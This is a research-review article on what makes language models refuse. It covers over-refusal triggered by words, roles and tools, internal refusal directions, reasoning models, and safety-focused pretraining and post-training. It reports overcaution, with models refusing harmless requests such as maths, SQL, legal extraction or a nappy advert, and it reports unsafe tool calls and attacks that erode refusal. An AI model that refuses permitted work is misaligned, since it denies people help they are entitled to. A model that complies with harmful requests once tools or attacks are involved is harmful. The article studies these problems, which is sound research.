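A few hundred examples of refusal can teach a model to decline harmful requests, but they may also teach it to decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If a model learns the wrong cues, its refusals will vary with things unrelated to harm.

Some variation is desirable. A model should decline to help someone steal documents from an office and still explain how to open a jammed filing cabinet. This is good context-sensitivity, because the refusal changes when the harm does. To measure the bad kind, researchers keep the harm constant and change something else, such as a synonym or the position of an instruction:

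context effect = P(refuse | request, context B) − P(refuse | request, context A)

If neither context makes the request more harmful than the other does, the effect should be zero.

### Harmless requests that resemble the training data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. One request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. GPT-4o removed the harmful content, leaving a question about how to retrieve documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". The team called these leftovers "refusal triggers" and used only those that GPT-4o was willing to answer.

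GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changed the wording but kept every object, event and action. Level 2 could drop one of them. Level 3 could drop any number, so the example became a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

The team fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, weighting the two parts of the loss:

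loss = α × loss on refusals + (1 − α) × loss on ordinary answers

With α = 1, the model learns only from refusals. The team retrained three models and tested two of them on the triggers: an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, modified to refuse very little, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The table shows how often each refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless requests | Llama 3: before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | Llama 2: before | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
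|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original triggers | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

Training made both models refuse harmless requests, but less often as the requests moved away from the training data. At α = 0.2, Level 1 rewording lowered refusal by less than a point in both models, and the large drop came at Level 3, which removes content. The models therefore seem to have learned to refuse requests about certain objects and actions, whatever the phrasing. Even before this training, Llama 2 refused the original triggers more often than the Level 3 versions, so the training didn't create the whole difference.

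Some of the over-refusal was unrelated to triggers. When the ordinary answers came from Alpaca, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems and 99% of questions about SQL, a database language. Xue and colleagues point out that SQL commands such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous, but maths problems rarely contain such words.

Replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 made from the triggers cut these rates to 1% and 5%. Alpaca probably worked less well because its requests look so different from the harmful ones that a model can learn to answer only requests like Alpaca's. When the answered requests closely match the refused ones, harm is the main difference left to learn. Even then, the model still refused 59% of the hardest harmless requests in OR-Bench, up from 17% before training.

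### The effect of a single word

Changes in wording affect released models more when researchers target the most influential words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested eight instruct models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families on harmless OR-Bench requests that each model tended to refuse. Replacing one influential word in each request with a synonym that had no harmful associations reduced refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an uninfluential word changed it by at most 2 points.

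This is consistent with the tiny effect of Level 1 rewording. GPT-4o reworded the triggers without targeting influential words, so it may have left many in place or swapped them for equally alarming ones.

The team also took ten words that strongly shifted Qwen3.5 4B towards refusal and appended them to 20 harmless requests, which the model otherwise refused less than 1% of the time. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words of similar length. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of what the user wanted. This mistake is understandable, because an unexplained alarming word makes a request harder to interpret, so the synonym test is better evidence of bad context-sensitivity.

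By the end of the prompt, different alarming words had shifted the model's activations in a similar direction, and the size of that shift predicted how much refusal rose. At the word itself, the change in activations depended mostly on which word it was and hardly predicted refusal.

Even within one model, how alarming a word is depends heavily on the request around it. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far each moved Qwen3.5 4B along this direction, once in harmless requests that the model tended to refuse and once in harmless requests that it almost always answered. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

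### Roles, earlier messages and tools

A user can also change a model's behaviour by saying who they are. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small instruct models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. They gave the models harmless OR-Bench requests on subjects such as violence and crime, and asked them to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Some prompts began with a statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court.

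The table shows refusal rates without and with that statement. The OR-Bench figures are averages over five topics.

| Model | OR-Bench, French | OR-Bench, German | Judgments, English | Judgments, French | Judgments, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% → 46.4% | 16.4% → 52.4% | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6% → 25.0% | 2.0% → 3.8% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
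| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% → 12.6% | 4.4% → 7.6% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

Unlike a synonym, a stated role provides some information about the user's purpose. Working for a court makes a legitimate purpose more likely, so mentioning that job should lower refusal if it has any effect. In Llama and Apertus, it raised refusal, sometimes by a large amount.

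Qwen's low starting refusal rate doesn't fully explain its stability. The statement raised Llama's log-odds of refusing on the English judgments by about 2.3. The same shift would have raised Qwen's refusal rate on them from 0.2% to about 1.9%, or about 31 paragraphs, but Qwen refused only about three. Language doesn't have a consistent effect either. In German, the statement tripled Llama's refusals on OR-Bench but hardly changed them on the judgments.

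Earlier messages in a conversation also affect compliance. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for 60 opinions, each naming an institution that deserved some criticism. When the conversation began with a harmless factual question on the same topic, all nine models complied less often, by between 4 and 35 points. After a model had refused an earlier request, compliance rose in some model families and fell in others. Compliance also falls when a model answers partially or asks for clarification, so refusal itself may have changed by less.

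In the same study, Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests to explain the same topic. The models complied every time with 263 of the rewritten requests. This is a desirable kind of sensitivity, since the models were evidently responding to what an answer would let someone do and not just to the subject.

Models also refuse less when they have tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or running a program. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 11% and 54% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Changing the system prompt altered the gap between the two settings but did not close it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when tools were merely available,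 refusal fell and the models' internal states had already shifted. Refusal fell further when the model had to act through the tools.

Good context-sensitivity would produce the opposite gap, since carrying out a harmful request is usually worse than describing how to do it. Post-training could explain the gap if it taught models to decline mostly in ordinary conversation. But pretraining could also explain it, because pretraining text contains far more examples of people declining in words than of programs declining to run a command.

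### Different reasons for refusing

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested whether the same direction controls every refusal, from declining to help with fraud to declining a question too vague to answer. The tests used three instruct models and 11 kinds of request, which covered several kinds of harm, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound unsafe.

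In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for different kinds of request usually had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

Yet adding almost any of the directions had the same effect: the model refused more but was no better at choosing what to refuse. The unmodified model refused half of the harmful requests in the test set and half of the harmless ones. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of both groups. An exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete questions, which barely changed either rate.

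The directions did affect how the models refused. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that the model isn't human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Directions that look quite different can still have a lot in common. If 11 directions of equal length all had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each would have a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. Pushing strongly along any of them would therefore also push strongly along the part they share. Results from sparse autoencoders were similar, with a small set of features active in many kinds of refusal and many other features specific to one or a few.

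This weakens the idea that a single direction controls all refusals, but doesn't overturn it. Adding one direction to a model's activations can make it refuse almost anything, so refusals probably do share a common mechanism. But with the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague and impossible requests, so signals other than that direction can also trigger the mechanism.

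Some of the difference between directions may also come from topic, because questions about hate speech and questions with missing details differ in more than the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* controlled for this with 213 sets of four requests. The requests in each set shared a topic and format, such as asking for someone's phone number. One was unanswerable because its subject didn't exist, one was improper because its subject was real and private, and the other two were close variants that a model should answer.

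The study used three instruct models and a further-trained version of each, which had learned both kinds of refusal from the same data in the same order. The directions for knowledge and safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. That is higher than most of the similarities between the 11 kinds, which would be expected if differences in topic had made those directions less similar, though the two studies measured at different layers.

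The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the part they share. This adds nothing to the cosine, because for two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the projection onto the line midway between them is always

√((1 + c) / 2)

Two completely unrelated directions would still score 0.71.

The classifier tests are more informative. A classifier trained to separate improper requests from their harmless variants was also 81% to 86% accurate at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones. A classifier trained on the questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the requests, not far above chance. The internal signs of a knowledge refusal therefore seem more specialised, perhaps because they depend on whether the model recognises a name.

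The paper describes refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to declining and a later part of the network supplies the reason. The features specific to each kind of refusal became prominent mainly in the last few layers, and adding them changed the reason that a model gave. But the two classifiers differed from the early layers onward, so the model may have some information about why it should refuse well before those last layers. The dataset also contains only requests that all six models handled as intended, which leaves out borderline cases where the two kinds of refusal might get mixed up.

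### When a reasoning model decides

A chat model that answers immediately has to either refuse or start complying within its first few words. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, which becomes part of the context for its answer.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) gave four open reasoning models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the reasoning affects the outcome, scores should vary less among answers that follow the same chain than among answers that follow different ones. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

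| Model | All answers to a request | Answers after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages somewhat overstate the influence of reasoning. If a model refuses a request 24 times out of 25 and complies once by chance, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within the five chains, even though the reasoning made no difference. The clearest evidence that reasoning affects refusal comes from individual requests where some chains always led to refusal and others always led to compliance.

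The team studied 32 such requests for each of two models, having the model continue from successively later points in its reasoning. In the DeepSeek version of Llama, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became clear more gradually.

The difference may come from training. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about written safety policies and used reinforcement learning. Many of the decisive openings also worked in the other DeepSeek model, which was trained to imitate the same larger model. But GPT-OSS is also larger than the DeepSeek model, so we can't tell from this comparison which factor matters.

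Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, seem to have found the opposite, that the decision comes at the very end. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, including both DeepSeek models above, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

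The two results are compatible if the probe was partly detecting harm. This is possible because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests in AdvBench, while its examples of non-refusal came from ordinary conversations. A model that will comply with a harmful request still has to reason about the harmful subject. The late drop might then be the point where the model stops considering the request and starts answering it, even if the first sentence had already made compliance likely.

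The drop isn't only a quirk of the probe, because something late in the process was suppressing refusal. Yin and colleagues found a small set of components that lowered the probe's score at that point, and switching some of them off made harmful answers much rarer. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more.

### Instructions and training in image models

Models that answer questions about images offer an unusually direct way to compare the effects of instructions and post-training. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested two InternVL3 models and Qwen2.5-VL on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from an image, so the correct response was closer to a knowledge refusal than a safety refusal.

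Telling the models to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence raised refusal by 19 to 45 points. Putting that instruction after the question instead of before it lowered refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models but raised it by 15 points in Qwen.

A model's refusal rate can look stable while the model changes which questions it refuses. Depending on the instruction, changing its position switched 14% to 24% of a model's replies from answering to refusing or the reverse. In one comparison, adding an irrelevant instruction about harmful requests lowered Qwen's refusal rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but 6.3% of the questions went from answered to refused and 7.9% went from refused to answered.

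The team also trained each model in four ways. The table shows refusal rates without any added instruction. SimPO is another form of preference optimisation.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

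DPO raised refusal by 54 points in Qwen but by fewer than 5 in the larger InternVL3 model, so these results don't show a typical effect of the method. The high refusal rates also overstate how often models simply declined, because after SFT or ORPO up to a third of replies combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. None of the trained models refused to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything, but describing an image is much easier than answering a question for which the image provides barely enough information.

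Safety instructions can have a similar effect on models that process audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of such models, reports that these instructions generally increased refusals of harmless requests, though one model hardly responded to the system prompt.

### What context-sensitivity shows about origins

This variation doesn't show that refusal was learned in post-training, because base models vary with context too. Pythia's refusal rate, for example, rises from 13% to 100% under an assistant prompt. A model that refuses because of one word or a sentence about the user's job may seem to have learned a shallow rule from a limited set of examples, but language models predict text from whatever comes before it, so some sensitivity to context is expected wherever refusal comes from.

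There is evidence that post-training data can make refusal depend more on surface cues. Xue and colleagues changed how models treated harmless requests by changing the training examples, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) links stock refusal phrases in training data to refusals triggered by particular words. Neither result shows that this dependence comes only from post-training. The three models that Xue and colleagues retrained had already been through post-training, since all were chat models or modified versions of chat models.

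Comparing released models doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training either. Zhang and colleagues ranked words for seven other models, and these rankings correlated with the Qwen3.5 4B ranking at between 0.36 and 0.76. The closest match was another Qwen3.5 model. Models in one family usually have similar pretraining data and similar post-training, so either could explain the resemblance.

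A better test would make the same change of context in a base model and in the instruct model built from it. It would need to measure the change in the odds of refusal, because percentage points can mislead when the starting rates differ. Suppose that adding a word raises refusal from 4% to 8% in the base model and from 40% to 58% in the instruct model. The odds roughly double in both, so post-training would have made the model much more likely to refuse in general but left its response to the word almost unchanged. Measured in percentage points, the increases are 4 and 18, which would wrongly suggest that post-training was responsible for most of the sensitivity.

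## Teaching refusal during pretraining

Researchers who pretrain their own models can test what pretraining contributes to refusal by changing the pretraining text and keeping post-training the same. If refusal depends partly on pretraining, models pretrained on different text should refuse differently, and refusals learned early may survive later training better. The experiment with six copies of an Olmo 2 checkpoint varied only the last stretch of pretraining. Three teams have changed the text from the start.

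They mostly report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply according to a judge model, and not refusal rates.

### Rewriting the web

*Safety Pretraining* describes SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, rated web pages for harm from 0 (harmless) to 5 and used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite those rated 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

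Pages rated 4 or 5 became the refusal dialogues in RefuseWeb. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the refusals came from many kinds of speakers. Llama then turned the same dialogues into articles explaining why the requests were wrong, which the team called moral education.

Finally, the team inserted a special marker, called a harm tag, at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. The model learns to predict this marker near harmful content. As the model generates text, a search method called SafeBeam uses those predictions to compare several continuations and drop the half most likely to lead to the marker.

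The team first gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The standard model produced harmful completions 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. All the models then received instruction tuning that included safety examples, after which they looked about equally safe. Finally, the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a harmless set of grade-school maths problems. The table shows harmful compliance after that step, as the team added one ingredient at a time.

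| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harm tags | About 8% |

The standard model lost much of its safety, while the model with every ingredient kept most of it. How much the standard model lost is less clear, because the paper calls its earlier rate near zero but also says it rose nearly fourfold, which would mean it started at around 10%.

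Filtering alone made the results slightly worse, perhaps because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points, but the team added the ingredients in only one order, and the dialogues' effect might have been larger or smaller in another position. The tags are designed to work with SafeBeam, which changes how the model's text is chosen, so the 20.0% in the row above is a better guide to what the model learned from the rewritten data. That is still about half the standard model's rate. Adding the tags only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%.

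SafeLM's special data was present from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether this was necessary. They pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the data at the start, after 20%, after 60%, or never, using only safe pages until then. With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the data after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never got it was the least safe. Starting at about 20% worked best after maths fine-tuning, while starting immediately worked best with SafeBeam.

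Starting earlier also gives the model more of the special data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But the amount of data can't fully explain the results, since the model with the most special data wasn't always the safest. The error bars appear to come from repeated sampling rather than repeated pretraining, so small differences between start times could be chance.

### Judging the text while reading it

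Removing harmful text from the pretraining corpus may not be enough to prevent harmful answers, because a model can infer them from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented drugs. Statements that a drug leads to heart failure counted as harmless, since patients ask about side effects, but questions about which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. A small model trained without any answers to harmful questions still answered 43.2% of them after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes reduced this rate to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

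Li and colleagues' alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts safety judgements into the text at regular intervals. They split each page into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each segment safe or unsafe, and inserted the label after the segment. They followed each unsafe label with the token that ends a text, so the model learned to stop there. Post-training used the same format, with one judgement of the request before the reply and another after each segment of the reply.

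The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. In the base model, the reflections cut the rate of harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92%. A variant that also included a short hint about what came next cut it to 1.01%.

Li and colleagues used the same set of unfinished harmful prompts as SafeLM's developers, yet their untreated model (9.89%) did better than SafeLM's treated one (11%). The judges and other settings presumably differ, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful. The reflections also teach a model to break off, and stopping after half a sentence isn't a refusal in the usual sense.

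Li and colleagues then tested which stage mattered by attacking the finished chat models in two ways. One attack supplies the opening of a harmful reply, and the other changes the wording of the request.

| Reflections used in | Harmful compliance, supplied opening | Harmful compliance, altered request |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
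| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the benefit came from post-training. Using reflections only in pretraining brought no benefit, and on the second attack the resulting model did considerably worse than the untreated one. But reflections in pretraining did help when post-training used them too. The model trained with reflections in both stages caught 91% of unsafe replies when asked to classify them, compared with 80% for the model trained with them only in post-training. This resembles the middle position on harm recognition, in that pretraining improved the model's judgement and post-training made that judgement affect its replies.

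### A character who comments from the start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) built on the persona selection account in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by adding a character of their own to the pretraining text.

A Qwen model used a constitution of 35 articles, on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm, to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Measured by tokens, half of these documents were harmful and half were harmless. Each comment responds to the text so far and may cite the constitution's articles by number. A special "assistant" marker precedes the comment, and the rest of the document continues as if the comment weren't there. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the pretraining text.

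The main experiment trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Two were controls, one trained on ordinary text and one that learned nothing from the harmful pages. The other three had comments throughout, only in the final stage, or both. All five then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answers in the character's voice. One tenth of the prompts concerned safety.

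Minder and colleagues call the attachment of this character to the assistant "persona binding". To measure it, they compared post-training on answers in the character's voice with post-training on the original answers to the same prompts:

binding gain = improvement in the model with comments − improvement in the ordinary model

The gain was clearly positive on moral dilemmas that offer a safe and a risky action, but much smaller for following the constitution and for resisting harmful requests. If the new answers were simply better training data, both models would have improved equally and the gain would have been zero.

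The team also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, then prompted the models in ways that would normally lead them to cite it. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited the article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. The ordinary model never cited it, but that model had no information that the article existed. The comparison therefore shows that material from pretraining carries over into the assistant's replies, but not how strongly it guides them.

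Testing only the base models would have missed most of the effect. Before post-training, the model with comments chose the action that fitted the constitution 52.1% of the time, against 49.3% for the ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. After identical post-training, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. On the moral dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. A base model can evidently carry a difference that appears only after post-training, so studies that look for the origins of refusal by testing base models alone could miss it.

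Refusal depended less on the early comments. All three versions with comments resisted attacks better than the controls, but comments in the final stage alone worked at least as well as comments throughout. The post-training answers mattered more. In a smaller set of models, with 1.7 billion parameters, average harmful compliance under attack ranged from 13.9% to 19.4% across the five versions when the answers were in the character's voice, and from 35.1% to 43.7% when the original answers were used.

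The early comments also didn't make refusal last. After the team trained the finished models further on chemistry texts, compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Comments throughout pretraining gave no clear protection against this. However, the same models kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. Removing the refusal direction had a similar result, as refusal collapsed in every version but the lead in values remained.

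This seems to conflict with the SafeLM result, where safety largely survived fine-tuning on maths. SafeLM's pretraining data contained actual refusals and less harmful text, which might explain the difference. However, when Minder and colleagues replaced their comments with reasons for refusing, the model resisted attacks less well than with the standard comments. The chemistry training may also have weakened safety more than one pass over maths problems would. Giving SafeLM and the persona models the same further training would test more fairly which pretraining data has a lasting effect.

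### The dispute over over-refusal

Li and colleagues say that SafeLM severely over-refuses. It gave acceptable answers to 88.7% of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for their standard model and 96.0% for their own. It refused to help advertise a more comfortable nappy, and it declined to write a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, partly because the style was not "culturally appropriate".

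They also blame over-refusal for SafeLM's low score on a test of following precise instructions (13%, against 27% for the standard model). But SafeLM declines only one everyday request in nine, which wouldn't halve its score. Either the test's unusual instructions caused many more refusals, or SafeLM's different post-training made it worse at following them.

*Safety Pretraining* reports no such increase in over-refusal in its test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, although its introduction mentions a modest one. Both findings could be right, because the two teams compared SafeLM with different models. SafeLM's developers gave their control the same instruction tuning as SafeLM, so any over-refusal caused by that tuning would appear in both. Li and colleagues' control had different post-training, so their comparison also includes the effect of that difference.

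Minder and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether SafeLM's over-refusal comes from its pretraining. On two sets of harmless requests, SafeLM refused 33.2%, about twice the rate of their own models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, almost the same as that of their models. Most of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from SafeLM's instruction tuning rather than its pretraining. The change also increased compliance with harmful requests, so some of SafeLM's safety came from the same tuning that made it refuse harmless ones.

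Pretraining could still have contributed something. Minder and colleagues ran SafeLM's harm classifier on a different collection of web text and had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 pages with the highest harm rating. Claude rated 61% harmless and only 2.7% severely harmful. If the ratings behind RefuseWeb were similarly unreliable, many of its refusals were made from harmless pages.

### Taught refusal and ordinary pretraining

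These experiments show that pretraining can teach refusal, or at least make harmful replies rarer before any post-training, but not that ordinary pretraining does so. Post-trained models wrote the moral lessons and the persona's comments, and presumably the refusal dialogues as well. The teams moved the kind of text normally used in post-training into pretraining. A base model trained on this text is more like one trained on many ChatGPT transcripts than like LLaMA 1.

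Only the untreated models are relevant to ordinary pretraining, but the teams didn't give those base models matched harmful and harmless requests in a chat format, so the tests provide little evidence about their refusals.

The results weaken the idea that post-training must create refusal from scratch. They also suggest that pretraining alone is not enough, since the reflections helped the finished chat model only when post-training used them.

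### Cost, revision and scale

Preparing the text can take more compute than training on it. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 GPU-hours to generate comments for their larger models, while pretraining one of those models took 6,300. Li and colleagues needed about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens.

The balance changes with size, because the cost of annotation depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training depends on the text and the number of parameters:

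annotation cost / training cost ∝ 1 / number of parameters

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text with equal efficiency would take roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, and the comments would add about 9% to that. Several models could also share one annotated corpus.

Changing the policy later is a harder problem. Developers revise what their models should refuse, but they can't edit pretraining without repeating it. Suppose a developer dropped an article from the constitution after pretraining and removed it from the post-training data. If the result of the experiment with missing articles carried over, the assistant would still cite that article at about a fifth of the usual rate. Durability is useful only while the developer still wants the behaviour. However, SafeLM's over-refusal halved with new post-training, so what a model learns about refusal in pretraining is far from permanent.

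Developers could limit the problem by intervening late in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, using about 20,000 GPU-hours for each. They added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up roughly 1% of the text, and tested how often the models chose a misaligned action over an aligned one. In the base model, the rate fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for good conduct, the rate was 9% for the model trained on these documents and 34% for the model trained without them.

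Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training, so a developer could revise them without restarting training from scratch. This result may depend on the kind of document, because Minder and colleagues found that comments added late in training had little effect on the model's values. Late comments were enough to make the model resist harmful requests, however, and refusal policy is the part that developers are most likely to revise.

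Pretraining text can have unexpected effects. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it behaved worse than the untreated model on questions related to those documents, but after post-training it behaved better than the untreated model.

Nobody has reproduced these effects on refusal at the scale of deployed models. The largest model in the refusal tests had 4 billion parameters, and the longest pretraining runs were around a tenth the length of Olmo 3's. The trends with model size are mixed. Li and colleagues' method stayed ahead at every size tested, but models that were trained on reflections only in post-training improved quickly at recognising unsafe text as they grew. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of early over late comments on moral dilemmas rose from about 4 points to 19 between the smaller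 and larger models, while resistance to attacks showed no such growth.

Deployed models also go through much more post-training, including long reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues leave open whether persona binding would survive it. Li and colleagues' protection against harmless fine-tuning required the provider to control both the training data and the chat template. Without those defences, harmful compliance after such fine-tuning rose from zero to about 21%.

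The nearest thing to evidence from a commercial developer is the very high refusal rate of the Qwen3.5 9B base model. Determining how much teaching refusal during pretraining contributed to that rate would require the model's training data and a matching model that wasn't taught to refuse.

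## Designing post-training and protecting refusal afterwards

Most developers can't redo pretraining, so they shape refusal through post-training. They also have to preserve it, because customers often fine-tune a finished model on their own data. Both tasks involve assumptions about where refusal comes from.

### What a training refusal should contain

A typical training refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by reasons. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim tested which part causes over-refusal. They took 256 requests with refusals from a safety dataset and used a language model to rewrite the refusals in several forms. One form kept both parts, one kept only the statement, and one kept only the reasons. Another version of the reasons named the requested act, for example "counterfeiting money is illegal".

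They fine-tuned four base models on each form, together with 1,024 everyday examples from Alpaca. They chose base models because an instruct model has already had safety training, usually on unpublished data, and its effects would mix with those of the new examples. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both refuse some harmful requests even before post-training, but each comparison started from the same weights, so earlier learning can't explain the differences between forms.

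For each model, the table shows the share of XSTest's safe questions it refused, then the share of harmful requests it complied with in another test, MaliciousInstruct.

| Base model | Statement and reasons | Statement only | Reasons only | Reasons naming the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% / 2% | 52% / 2% | 29% / 6% | 20% / 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% / 0% | 44% / 1% | 25% / 6% | 17% / 8% |
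| Gemma 2 9B | 56% / 3% | 50% / 0% | 32% / 3% | 28% / 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% / 2% | 69% / 0% | 35% / 3% | 28% / 6% |

Dropping the statement cut refusals of safe questions by 24 to 32 points, and naming the act cut them by another 4 to 9. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly in most models. This increase may be smaller than it looks, because when GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead of Llama 3.3 70B, none of the models trained on reasons alone complied with more than 2% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct.

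The over-refusal rates are high partly because the judge counted vague or partial help with a safe question as a refusal. But by the same standard, Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B refused only 15% of the safe questions and complied with 4% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a refusal's form, but 256 examples don't replace a full safety programme.

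Kim and Kim think that a fixed opening, such as an apology, encourages a model to link refusal with alarming words. To test this, they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons for refusing, and Llama's refusals of safe questions rose from 29% to 56%. The problem is evidently the repeated opening more than the apology, which fits Labunets' argument about refusals that share a first word. Using 15 different refusal statements helped Llama, but it didn't help Gemma on XSTest, and it raised Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to about 10%.

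They also added the stock statement only to training refusals for requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. The paper describes compliance with questions about the other words as largely unchanged, but Llama's compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word.

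The Llama model trained only on stock statements refused 52% of safe questions after 256 safety examples and 84% after 2,048. The model trained only on reasons refused about 30% in both cases. A single sentence of reasons, about as long as the stock statement, worked roughly as well as the full explanation, so length doesn't explain the difference.

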